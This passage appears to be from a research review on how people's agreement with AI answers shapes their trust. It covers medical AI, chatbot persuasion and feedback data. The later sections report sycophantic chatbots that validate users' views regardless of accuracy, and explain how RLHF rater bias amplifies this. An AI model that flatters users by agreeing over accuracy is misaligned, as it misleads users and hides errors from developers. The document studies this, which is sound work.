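| True, chatbot said false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, chatbot said false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, chatbot said true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

People's trust in a headline moved in the direction of the chatbot's verdict, even when the chatbot was politically opposed to them or the verdict was wrong. A wrong verdict on a true headline lowered trust by as much as a correct verdict raised it. Politics mattered in a few cases. In the first experiment, a politically distant chatbot raised trust less when it confirmed a true headline that favoured the other side. In the second, people lost less trust in false headlines that suited their politics.

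A change in trust is a weaker test than a change of answer, because many readers will have had no firm view of the headline, and many verdicts must have matched what readers already suspected. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested contradiction more directly by having a chatbot argue openly against participants' positions on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. One conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued, compared with a group that chatted about autumn. On the full five-point attitude scale, the average shift was about half a point.

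Velez and colleagues chose a basic income as the topic partly because few Americans have settled views on it. They also measured attitudes straight after the conversation, when the arguments were fresh. Even so, being contradicted by the chatbot was not enough to make people resist it. People who had supported a basic income changed their views more than those who had opposed it.

Other participants spent eight weeks with a chatbot that argued against their position on basic income only when the subject came up naturally. Their support for basic income moved by about one point, too little to distinguish from zero. The chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40 percent of them. In ordinary use, people may keep their political views mainly because they rarely ask a chatbot about politics.

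### People with no firm belief

People often ask an AI questions on which they have no belief to defend. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro studied such questions in five experiments with 3,132 people (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 2026). Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also ask an AI or, in the last experiment, saw its answer automatically. The researchers picked questions that the AI nearly always got wrong.

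| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 44% | 3% |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

In the last three experiments, when no money was at stake, people with AI got 9% of the questions right, compared with 28% for people without it. The second experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and people with AI scored 76, compared with 30 for people without it. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up a correct answer that they knew or could have worked out.

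Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was wrong. But participants couldn't have known that the questions had been chosen to make the AI fail. In the versions with money at stake, they gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, so answering paid off on average if they were more than 50% likely to be right. Someone used to chatbots that are mostly right could reasonably have expected better odds than that, though it was a mistake to treat a question about an obscure visual detail as typical.

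The experiments didn't record whether participants looked up the answers elsewhere. But they suggest that an AI can supply a belief as well as contradict one. A person who would have said "I don't know", and might then have looked it up, now has an answer and feels fairly sure of it. Researchers at the Wharton business school who did similar work call this "cognitive surrender". According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, people in that research accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time.

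### Why the results differ

The two groups of findings conflict less than they seem to. The studies of psychologists and police officers find that people prefer advice that agrees with them to advice that contradicts them. The ear study and the persuasion experiments show that people often accept contradicting advice. The same person could do both, for example by accepting nearly all agreeing answers and 79% of contradicting ones. The studies vary most in how often people give way when the AI contradicts them.

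| Study | Contradicting answers accepted | AI accuracy | Time since the person's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | 79% | 95% | Three months |
| Wies and colleagues | 52% | 80% | At least two weeks |
| *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* | About 48% | 100% on facts | Moments |
| Roser and colleagues | 34% | 85% | Separate viewing |

Clinicians accepted the most accurate of the medical AI systems most often, but accuracy doesn't explain how often they accepted the others. The AI for Barrett's oesophagus was more accurate than the one for melanoma, yet clinicians followed it less. They followed both too little. When they disagreed with the AI, the melanoma system was right 71% of the time and the Barrett's system 77%. If clinicians had accepted every answer, they would have made 296 errors instead of 413 in the melanoma study, and 154 instead of 264 in the Barrett's study.

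The clinicians also did not distinguish well between good and bad advice. In the melanoma study, they accepted 55% of the contradicting answers that were right and 44% of those that were wrong, and for Barrett's oesophagus they accepted 36% and 29%. The advised people in the hybrid confirmation tree study did slightly better, accepting 34% of the right contradicting answers and 20% of the wrong ones. If overrides came mostly from careful checks, people would accept far more of the right answers than of the wrong ones. These clinicians seem to have had a general level of deference to the AI, which they adjusted only a little from case to case.

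**Expertise** makes people less likely to accept contradicting answers in some studies. The professors in the ear study accepted 66% of them, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior ones. Among the endoscopists, the experts accepted 28% and the others 36%. Experts have good reason to give way less often, because they are more often right, but the professors, of whom there were only three, gave way too rarely. With the AI's help they reached 90% accuracy, while the senior residents, who had started well behind them, reached 94%.

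In the melanoma study, the 15 best clinicians made the opposite mistake and overrode the AI too rarely. The AI was wrong in two-thirds of the cases where it disagreed with them, but they accepted 19 of its 39 contradicting answers. The 20 worst clinicians accepted about the same proportion, 58 of 128. The best clinicians' errors rose from 26 to 38, though some of that rise may be chance, because clinicians who do unusually well in one round tend to do less well in the next.

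Knowledge of the subject may help people most when an AI explains its answer. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of diagnosis research from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes how physicians and laypeople responded to a language model's explanations. Laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing explanation for a wrong answer.

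Differences in **confidence** matter within a person as well as between people. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, participants switched sides less often on claims they had initially felt strongly about. In the study by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation also seemed to move people with stronger views less, but this result depended on how they analysed the data. On the film questions, by contrast, participants with no money at stake rated their confidence at only 30 out of 100 without AI, and with AI they mostly accepted its answer.

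The clarity of the AI's answer also seems to matter. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, people switched positions more often when the response gave more facts and sources, and less often when it was hedged. An earlier study of news headlines, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), found that people were less likely to believe a true headline that went against their politics if the model's verdict was uncertain. That pattern disappeared when the model correctly identified the headline as true. Prior beliefs may influence people mainly when the AI gives no clear answer.

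**Committing to an answer first** could make people more reluctant to change it. In Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' experiment, people who had chosen a diagnosis moments earlier changed it only 46% of the time. This reluctance would help explain why acceptance was high in the ear study, where few clinicians can have remembered what they had said about a particular image three months before. They typically spent three seconds on each reading with the AI's label showing, so many may never have formed their own opinion. Accepting the label may have felt to them like giving a first opinion, though the researchers counted it as accepting a contradiction.

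But timing can't be the whole explanation. The people in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* had also just given their own answer, and could see it marked on the scale, yet they yielded to the AI more often than the endoscopists, who judged the videos again in a separate round. The studies differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of answering first. To do that, researchers would have to give two groups the same cases and the same AI, and ask only one group to answer before seeing the AI's answer.

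**Stakes** have the best experimental support because Marcoccia and colleagues assigned them at random. In the third experiment, participants who stood to win or lose ten cents on each question asked the AI on an average of 4.5 questions out of six, compared with 5.3 without those stakes. In the fourth, where the AI's answer appeared whether or not participants wanted it, the stakes doubled their accuracy from 7% to 14%. The advice was no better, so they must have overridden it more often. Accuracy without AI was still much higher, at 27%.

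It is less clear that higher stakes would improve decisions when the AI is usually right. Overriding helped with the film questions because the AI was nearly always wrong. If higher stakes make people more sceptical of all advice, the clinicians in the melanoma and Barrett's studies, who already rejected too many right answers, would do worse. To help in both situations, higher stakes would have to make people look for evidence. Yazan and colleagues recorded checks but offered everyone the same bonus, so their experiment can't show whether money makes people check more.

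## How agreement comes to stand for accuracy in users' trust

People's willingness to accept an AI's answer also depends on how often they think it has been right before, which they often have little way of knowing. The traveller may ask a chatbot fifty questions while planning her trip and learn the true answer to only a few. She can compare the chatbot's other answers only with what she already believed. If she uses those beliefs to decide which answers are right, she will judge the chatbot by how often it agrees with her.

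Trusting a source because it agrees with you can be reasonable. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, point out that agreement is a useful sign of accuracy when two people are usually right and reach their answers independently. It misleads when they make the same mistakes or when one of them adjusts her answers to match the other's.

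### What agreement reveals about accuracy

If a user is right on yes-or-no questions with probability *a*, an AI with probability *b*, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

*a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

In the earlier worked example, the user is right 70% of the time and the AI is right 90% of the time, but they agree on only 66% of questions. If she takes that rate as the AI's accuracy, she underestimates it by 24 points. Even an AI that never made a mistake would agree with her only 70% of the time, because it would contradict her whenever she was wrong. A system that repeated her own view would always agree with her, though it would be right only 70% of the time.

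Checking only the answers that contradict her doesn't solve the problem. Suppose she looks up each of them, always finds the truth, and counts every answer that agrees with her as right. The last column of the table shows how accurate each system would then seem to her.

| System | Actually right | Agrees with her | Seems right if she checks only contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent AI, usually right | 90% | 66% | 93% |
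| Independent AI, always right | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Independent AI, no better than a coin | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| Echo of her own view | 70% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose a user checks an AI's answers only when they contradict her beliefs. If the AI is good, these checks bring her estimate of its accuracy close to the truth. But she never checks an AI that only repeats her beliefs, so it seems as good to her as an AI that is always right.

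Agreement is also not very sensitive to accuracy. For this user, an independent AI that is ten percentage points more accurate agrees with her only four points more often. For a user who is right half the time, the agreement rate is 50% however accurate the AI is. Agreement is therefore least informative for people who know the least about a subject.

Users can judge an AI's accuracy better from agreement if they consider how sure they are of their own answers. Suppose the same user is sure of half her answers, and right on 90% of those, and guesses on the other half. On the questions she is sure of, an AI that is right 90% of the time would agree with her 82% of the time, and an AI that is right 60% of the time would agree with her 58% of the time. That gap of 24 points is twice as large as the gap across all questions. Pescetelli and Yeung argue that people do something like this, giving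 agreement more weight when they are confident. This helps them tell more accurate independent advisers from less accurate ones, but an AI that echoes the user's answers would still agree with her every time.

A user would be suspicious of an AI that always agreed with her only if she knew how often she was wrong. If she thinks she is nearly always right, she would expect a good AI to agree with her nearly always.

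### Experiments that varied agreement

Pescetelli and Yeung tested this by showing people two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second and asking which had more. They adjusted the difficulty so that everyone answered correctly about 70% of the time. After each judgement, participants heard the opinion of one of four virtual advisers and could revise their answer. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

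In one experiment, with 46 people, one adviser was right 80% of the time but agreed with the participant only 60% of the time, while another was right 60% of the time and agreed 80% of the time. Both agreed equally often when the participant was right, so the inaccurate adviser's extra agreement came entirely from endorsing mistakes. When the participant was wrong, the inaccurate adviser agreed five times out of six and the accurate one only once in six.

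Without feedback, participants reported more trust in advisers who agreed with them, and accuracy had no detectable effect on their ratings. With feedback, accuracy affected trust most, but participants still gave some extra trust to advisers who agreed with them. Their behavior was less distorted than their ratings. Even without feedback, accurate advisers seemed to change participants' confidence more than inaccurate ones did, though agreement had the larger effect. In an earlier experiment in which the advisers' errors were independent of the participants', people could tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones about as well without feedback as with it.

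Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found a similar effect with machine advice. They asked 301 participants to predict whether people at real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. Each participant saw predictions from one of three models. The first 20 cases were chosen because most people felt sure of their answers. All three models were right on 70% of these cases, but they agreed with participants' first answers on about 45%, 67% or 90% of them. The models then gave identical predictions on ten harder cases.

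On the harder cases, people who had seen the most agreement from the model followed it more than people who had seen the least. When it contradicted them, they switched to its answer more often, by about half a standard deviation. They relied on it more whether it was right or wrong. They also thought it was more accurate and competent, although its record was no better.

In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 people how accurate the model had been on the first 20 cases, either 50% or 80%. Earlier agreement then no longer had a clear effect on how often people followed the model. But those told it was 80% accurate still rated it as more competent and reliable if it had agreed with them. Lu and Yin suggest that when people learned the model was right despite many disagreements, they doubted themselves, which offset their lower opinion of it.

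Agreement doesn't always increase reliance. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022), 493 people predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested. On ten hard cases in the first part, the algorithm agreed with each participant nine times, five times or once. The amount of agreement had little effect on how much people relied on the algorithm afterwards, although without feedback, more agreement made them more confident in their predictions. Two differences from Lu and Yin's experiment may explain this. Fogliato and colleagues varied agreement on cases where people were unsure, and disagreement on such cases is weak evidence of who is the better judge. They also told participants that the algorithm's probabilities were well calibrated, so people had less need to work out its quality.

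### Language models with a hidden record

Lu and Yin kept accuracy the same and varied agreement. The language-model experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* did the reverse. Students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. For each student, the model argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations or for the wrong answer in all four. Either way, it agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed. The table shows how often it persuaded students in that conversation.

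| Last question | Feedback after each answer | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student sure, and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student sure, and right | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people found a model that had been wrong four times in a row about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The difference in the last row could be chance. We would expect this if people judge a model by how often it agrees with them, since both models had agreed equally often. But the experiments never varied agreement, so they can't show that more agreement would have raised trust.

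The students had some sense of when the model was wrong. In the first conversation, when the model contradicted them, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. Among students who got no feedback, those with the always-wrong model also reported more mistakes than those with the always-right model, but they had not acted on this impression by the last question. Trust was high from the start, rather than growing gradually with a good record, and fell only when feedback exposed mistakes.

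### Ratings of an AI that takes sides

In the dot and dating experiments, people saw many answers before they judged the adviser, but on a question they care about, they may judge it by a single answer. Across two studies in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) gave 1,372 people a false claim about gun control and a correction from an automated fact-checker. In the first study, people's prior beliefs predicted both how much they still believed the claim after the correction and what they thought of the fact-checker.

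In the second study, the researchers told people how accurate the fact-checker was. People told it was 67% accurate still believed the claim more if it fitted their prior beliefs, and this pattern was weaker among those told it was 97% accurate. However, people's prior beliefs were more closely related to how reliable they thought the fact-checker was when they had been given an accuracy figure, especially the lower one. A figure of 67% may let people decide that the fact-checker was wrong this time. Telling users how accurate a system is may therefore not stop them from judging it by whether it agreed with them.

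It is partly reasonable for users to treat agreement as a sign of accuracy. Suppose someone is 90% sure of a belief and thinks a new fact-checker is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or useless, meaning right half the time. A good one would contradict her 18% of the time and a useless one 50% of the time. If the fact-checker contradicts her, the probability that it is good falls from 50% to about 26%. If it agrees with her, the probability rises only to about 62%. Contradiction lowers her trust about twice as much as agreement raises it, because she already expected a good fact-checker to agree with her. Her reasoning is sound as long as she is right 90% of the time about such things. If she is overconfident, she will lower her trust in good fact-checkers too much when they contradict her.

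In one experiment, 66 Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative rated screenshots of answers from chatbots set up to be liberal, moderate or conservative. On a seven-point scale, they rated a chatbot about half a point higher for competence and reliability, and about one point higher for ethics, when its answer fitted their politics than when it went against them. But they trusted moderate answers nearly as much as agreeing ones, so the chatbots seem to have lost more trust by contradicting people than they gained by agreeing.

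Half of the answers came with citations, but the citations made no clear difference to trust, even when the answer contradicted the reader's beliefs. Because participants saw only screenshots, the study doesn't show whether they would have opened the sources. The researchers inferred participants' beliefs from political labels, so some answers they counted as contradictions may not have contradicted the person reading them.

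### Leading questions

An AI may agree with a user because they both know the answer, or because of how she phrased the question. If a traveller types "countries I can visit without a visa", the answer will tend to focus on places where she doesn't need one. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of such questions on search engines and chatbots, with 9,906 participants.

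Researchers asked 768 people what they believed about six topics, such as caffeine and nuclear energy, and then what search term they would use to learn more. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned to one side. The lean matched people's beliefs only weakly, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.24. The correlation was stronger, at 0.34, when another 713 people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of that group said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed. People seem to ask leading questions mostly without meaning to.

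Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the first group's opinion of nuclear energy was 1.4 standard deviations more favourable than the second group's. Opinions also differed in the direction of the search on all five other topics, though by less. In a follow-up, people saw identical results labelled with different search terms, and their opinions didn't differ, so the search results had changed people's minds rather than the wording itself.

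The ChatGPT study used four of the same topics. Each of its 774 participants read an answer from GPT-3.5, an older ChatGPT model, to one of two opposing queries. The answers acknowledged the other side. For example, the one on caffeine's health benefits also warned of insomnia and a fast heartbeat. People's beliefs still followed the direction of the query, and the two groups ended up about half a standard deviation apart on nuclear energy, gas prices and crime rates.

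These beliefs could affect what people did. In a laboratory study, 346 Dutch students searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who had read about benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had read about risks.

Narrow questions explain only a small part of why people keep their beliefs. In a study of 751 people who researched caffeine, each one-point difference in belief before searching corresponded to a 0.64-point difference afterward among those who used their own search terms. The figure was only slightly lower, at 0.55, among those told to search for both benefits and risks.

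Asking people to correct for their own wording only partly worked. Doing a second search didn't help, perhaps because people worded it much like the first. Asking people to first imagine the results of the opposite search roughly halved the gap between the benefits and risks groups, from 1.67 points to 0.87 on a seven-point scale.

Changing the answers worked better. Leung and Urminsky built a search engine that could quietly replace the results for a person's own query with balanced ones, or mix the two. They also built two chatbots based on ChatGPT, one that gave the most relevant answer to the user's question and one that gave a balanced answer of about the same length, with several perspectives. Among people who asked about age and mental abilities, those who got the balanced answer had a more positive view of how abilities change with age, averaging 3.98 compared with 3.40 for the other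 group. Both groups found their answers equally useful and relevant.

This suggests that developers could broaden answers without annoying users, and that users don't notice when an answer is narrow. The studies didn't test whether balanced answers made beliefs more accurate, and on a question with one right answer, like the traveller's, a survey of both sides might only confuse her. Leung and Urminsky also didn't follow people's trust over time. But users who don't realise that their questions lead the chatbot to agree with them will tend to credit it with being right.

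### Chatbots that agree too readily

A sycophantic chatbot may agree with a user who asks a balanced question if she revealed her opinion earlier in the conversation. Developers partly create this tendency when they train models on people's ratings. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a study of personal conflicts, rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than others. If users judged accuracy well, they would trust sycophantic chatbots less.

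*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports research in which people trusted a sycophantic AI more and thought it was less biased. This makes sense if people see their own view as neutral, since an AI that shares it will then seem neutral too. The paper also describes experiments by Rathje and colleagues (2025), in which short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People also thought more highly of their own intelligence and empathy afterward, and were more willing to use such a chatbot again.

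It is less clear whether people reward agreement or punish disagreement. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of the same OpenAI model. They gave one version no special instructions, told two to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and told an "objective" version to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. In separate tests, the researchers pressed each version to change its answers to factual questions. The objective version ended up right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

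People trusted the objective version less than the ordinary one (an average of 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26). They also found it less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. But the sycophantic versions were rated no better than the ordinary one. The ordinary version was already quite agreeable, siding with the user's stated view 72% of the time on one set of opinion questions, so making it more agreeable may have had little effect. As with the political chatbots, the main effect was that people gave lower ratings to the AI that disagreed.

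But the instructions also changed the model's tone, so people may have disliked the way it disagreed. Since the policy questions had no agreed right answers, participants never had to choose between a pleasant chatbot and one they knew to be more accurate. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) separates the possible effects better. It compares an agreeable AI with a neutral one that presents several perspectives and, in two of its studies, also with one that argues back.

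Some users discount a chatbot's constant agreement. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who noticed that ChatGPT would validate any position, and then found its feedback meaningless. If a chatbot would agree with any position, its agreement is no evidence that the user is right. A user who only tells the chatbot her real opinion may not notice this, because she won't see it agree with the opposite one.

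### Confidence without discovery

Agreement can raise people's confidence in themselves as well as in the AI. Batista and Griffiths show that this can happen to someone who has no confirmation bias and weighs evidence correctly, if she is mistaken about where the evidence comes from.

Suppose a user is trying to work out a rule for sets of three numbers. She thinks "even numbers going up by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely, and tells the AI the first is her guess. Suppose the first rule allows 10 sets and the second allows 100, including those 10. The AI offers 8-10-12. She treats this as a random pick from the sets the true rule allows, which would make it ten times as likely under the first rule, so she becomes 91% confident in that rule. A second such example makes her 99% confident. But the AI chose both examples to fit her guess and would have done so whichever rule was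 true, so they are not evidence for either rule.

Batista and Griffiths prove that such an exchange leaves belief in each rule unchanged on average across many people like her. As the exchanges continue, though, each person becomes more certain of the rule she happened to suggest. If the AI had ignored her guess and picked at random from all the sets of even numbers, nine out of ten examples would have shown her that the first rule was wrong.

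The experiment involved 557 people and a version of GPT-5.1. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it, and said how confident they were. They then saw two more sequences, guessing again each time. The rule was that all three numbers were even. The table shows how many participants found it.

| How the AI chose the sequences | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random, from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% |
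| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| No instructions on choosing, but told to praise the participant | 11.8% |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Ordinary chatbot with no special instructions | 5.9% |

People who saw random sequences, chosen without regard to their guesses, found the rule most often, five times as often as those who used the ordinary chatbot. More people dropped out of the random group before the end, but too few to explain the difference. Users of the ordinary chatbot still became more confident, about as much as people whose AI was instructed to confirm their guesses. It is less clear whether contradiction helps, because the difference between the results for sequences that contradicted people's guesses and those that fitted them could be due to chance.

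People solving a number puzzle have little to go on except the AI's examples, whereas a traveller could check visa rules on the consulate's website. But if she first tells the chatbot that she thinks she doesn't need a visa, and it replies with three cases of people who didn't need one, she may feel she has already checked.

A user may not need to tell a chatbot her view each time, because some chatbots now remember earlier conversations. Thaler and Wang (2026), in *AI-Induced Confirmation Bias*, have registered a trial of this at University College London, with a planned 1,000 participants. People first tell an AI interviewer what they think of President Trump's policies on trade and the economy, and how they expect public approval of those policies to change. They then predict whether approval will rise, most of them with help from an AI that either can or can't see the interview. Thaler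 and Wang expect the AI's forecasts to lean further towards people's existing views when it can see the interview, and people's own forecasts to follow. They will also measure how much people would pay for the memory feature. The August 2026 registration includes no results.

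## How selective checking skews feedback data

Users who mainly check the answers that contradict them misjudge how accurate a chatbot is, and so does a developer who relies on their error reports. Suppose users ask a chatbot 1,000 yes-or-no questions. It agrees with them on 700, of which 10% are wrong, and contradicts them on 300, of which 20% are wrong. Users check 10% of the agreeing answers and 60% of the contradicting ones, and report every error they find.

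| | Agreeing answers | Contradicting answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Wrong | 70 | 60 | 130 |
| Checked | 70 | 180 | 250 |
| Errors found | 7 | 36 | 43 |

The chatbot's true error rate is 13%. If the developer looks only at checked answers, the rate seems to be 17.2% (43 out of 250), because most checked answers contradict the user's beliefs, and those answers are wrong more often. If the developer counts every unchecked answer as right, the rate seems to be 4.3% (43 out of 1,000).

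Answers that contradict users' beliefs account for 84% of the errors users find but only 46% of all errors. A team that fixes what users report will therefore spend little time on the mistakes that the chatbot and its users share.

Error reports can fall even as the chatbot gets worse. Suppose the developer makes it more agreeable, so that it reverses 100 of its 300 contradicting answers. If those 100 are typical, 80 were right and are now wrong, while 20 were wrong and are now right. Errors rise from 130 to 190. But the 100 answers now agree with users, who check only a tenth of such answers, so reported errors fall from 43 to 39.

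### Partial verification bias

Medical researchers have long had this problem with diagnostic tests. They measure a test's accuracy by comparing its results with those of a more reliable method, such as a biopsy. Biopsies are invasive and expensive, so doctors perform them mostly on patients who test positive. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) describes how this distorts accuracy estimates. One of the paper's datasets covers 900 patients who had a breast scan that uses light to look for cancer. Only 88 of them had a biopsy. Among those 88, the scan seemed to detect 79% of cancers, but the corrected estimate was 29%.

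In the chatbot example, a contradiction is like a positive test and an error is like the disease. Of all the chatbot's errors, 46% contradict the user's beliefs, but among the errors that users find, the share is 84%. A user who judged by the errors she had found would conclude that wrong answers usually contradict her, which would seem to justify checking only the answers that contradict her.

Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983 that assumes unchecked cases in each group are wrong as often as checked ones. This amounts to dividing the errors found in each group by the share of the group that was checked. The 7 errors found among agreeing answers, divided by 10%, give 70, and the 36 found among contradicting answers, divided by 60%, give 60, for a correct total of 130. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method to patients who have had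 three screening tests. A developer could likewise group answers by topic and by the user's confidence, as well as by whether the answer agrees with the user's belief.

The correction works only if the developer knows which answers agreed with users' beliefs. Otherwise, they can only divide all 43 errors by the overall checking rate of 25%, which gives an estimate of 172. The developer also needs to know how many checks found nothing wrong. A traveller who opens the consulate's website and finds that the chatbot was right has no error to report, and the chat log won't show that she checked.

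If users never check answers that agree with their beliefs, the developer cannot calculate how many of those answers are wrong. Anywhere from none to all 700 could be wrong, so the developer would know only that the overall error rate was between 6% and 76%.

A few checks may not be enough either. With 70 checks of agreeing answers, users could easily find 4 or 10 errors instead of 7, which would make the estimate for that group 40 or 100. If they checked only 1% of agreeing answers, or 7 in all, they would have a 48% chance of finding no errors, which would make the estimate zero. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* used simulations to show that such corrections are unreliable when researchers find few cases of disease among patients who tested negative. For the breast scan, for example, the published percentages imply that doctors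 found 7 cancers among 51 biopsied patients with negative scans, and that the correction scales these up to about 114 cancers among 833 patients. The corrected detection rate of 29% has a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 45%.

Users may also pick which agreeing answers to check based on what looks odd. If 20% of the answers they pick are wrong, instead of 10%, they will find 14 errors, and the estimated number of errors among all agreeing answers will double to 140. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* makes the same point about doctors whose decision to refer a patient for further tests depends partly on other information about the patient.

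Finally, the checks may be biased. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* uses the term differential verification for studies in which some patients get a different reference test from the rest. Similarly, a traveller might read the consulate's rules carefully when an answer contradicts their belief but glance at one search result when it agrees. If checks of agreeing answers caught only half the errors, the correction would estimate about 35 errors in that group instead of 70. Careful checks of a random sample of answers would avoid most of these problems.

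### Who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down

Developers also collect user ratings, but most users never leave one. According to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026), people rate an answer when it delights them or, far more often, when something goes wrong. The paper cites a deployed system whose ratings suggested that 34% of its answers were good. After correcting for this selection bias, the estimate was 83%.

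This skew is hard to correct because very different systems can get the same ratings. Suppose 1,000 answers receive 20 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down. It could be that 400 answers were good and 5% of all users left a rating, or that 800 were good and 2.5% of satisfied users and 15% of dissatisfied ones left a rating. Morandi and Viswanathan simulated such feedback and found that the plain average was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their best method was off by 4 to 13 points, but it needed rough outside figures for how often thumbs-up arrive and how far thumbs-down outnumber them. Without those figures, their estimates were off by 22 to 33 points.

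Complaints from dissatisfied users make a system look worse than it is, while unnoticed errors in answers that match users' beliefs make it look better. Correcting for who leaves a rating would not reveal these errors, because Morandi and Viswanathan count an answer as good if a person would find it satisfactory. A traveller who wrongly believes she needs no visa will be satisfied with a chatbot that tells her she doesn't, and its wrong answer would count as good.

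### When raters miss their own mistakes

Many developers also ask people to compare two answers and choose the better one. Suppose a rater compares a right and a wrong answer to each of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. She already has a belief about each question, and 300 of her beliefs are wrong. She discovers 180 of these mistakes (60%), perhaps because the answer that contradicts her prompts her to check. Otherwise she chooses the answer she already believed. She therefore chooses the wrong answer in the remaining 120 comparisons, or 12% of the total, and every one of those wrong answers agrees with her belief.

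Suppose another rater with the same beliefs looks up every answer but clicks the wrong button 12% of the time, at random. Both raters reward 120 wrong answers, but a model would learn different things from each rater's feedback.

| | Rater who clicks wrong at random | Rater who misses her own mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rewarded | 120 | 120 |
| How often a right answer wins if it agrees with her belief | 88% | 100% |
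| How often a right answer wins if it contradicts her belief | 88% | 60% |
| Times she prefers the agreeing answer | 652 | 820 |

The random clicks average out over many comparisons. A right answer wins 88% of the time whether or not it agrees with the rater, so training a model on enough of these comparisons doesn't reward agreement itself. For the rater who misses her own mistakes, a right answer wins much more often if it agrees with her, and collecting more of her ratings would only make that pattern clearer.

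Asking several people to rate each pair helps much less if they share the same misconceptions. Suppose three raters vote. If each makes a random mistake 12% of the time, the majority will choose the wrong answer only 4% of the time. But if all three hold the same false belief and each has a 60% chance of discovering it, the majority will still choose the wrong answer 35% of the time, compared with 40% for a single rater. If each had less than a 50% chance, adding raters would make the result worse. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises a similar concern about the conditions raters work in. If those conditions affect all raters alike, the raters will agree, and a developer who uses their agreement as a test of quality won't notice the bias.

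### How training can amplify the preference

Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. If it learns to give higher scores to answers that agree with the user, training the chatbot on those scores can make it sycophantic.

In the example, if a reward model could identify the correct answer, the ratings would still train it to favour that answer, which wins 60% of the time even when it contradicts the user. However, a reward model often can't identify the correct answer but can easily detect the user's belief if she has stated it. It will then predict that she prefers the agreeing answer, as she does in 82% of comparisons. Even if she discovered all her mistakes, she would prefer the agreeing answer 70% of the time, because she is usually right. A reward model can therefore learn to favour agreement even from perfectly accurate ratings, and missed mistakes strengthen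 this effect.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the conditions under which this process makes a chatbot more sycophantic. Under the usual statistical model of comparisons, the difference between two answers' rewards equals the log-odds that people prefer one to the other. If raters choose an answer 60% of the time, the difference is the natural log of 60/40, or about 0.4. They considered questions on which the user holds a false belief and averaged these log-odds over pairs of answers, one agreeing with the user and one correcting them. If the average favours the agreeing answers, an ideal reward model will too, and mild training to increase its reward will make the chatbot agree more.

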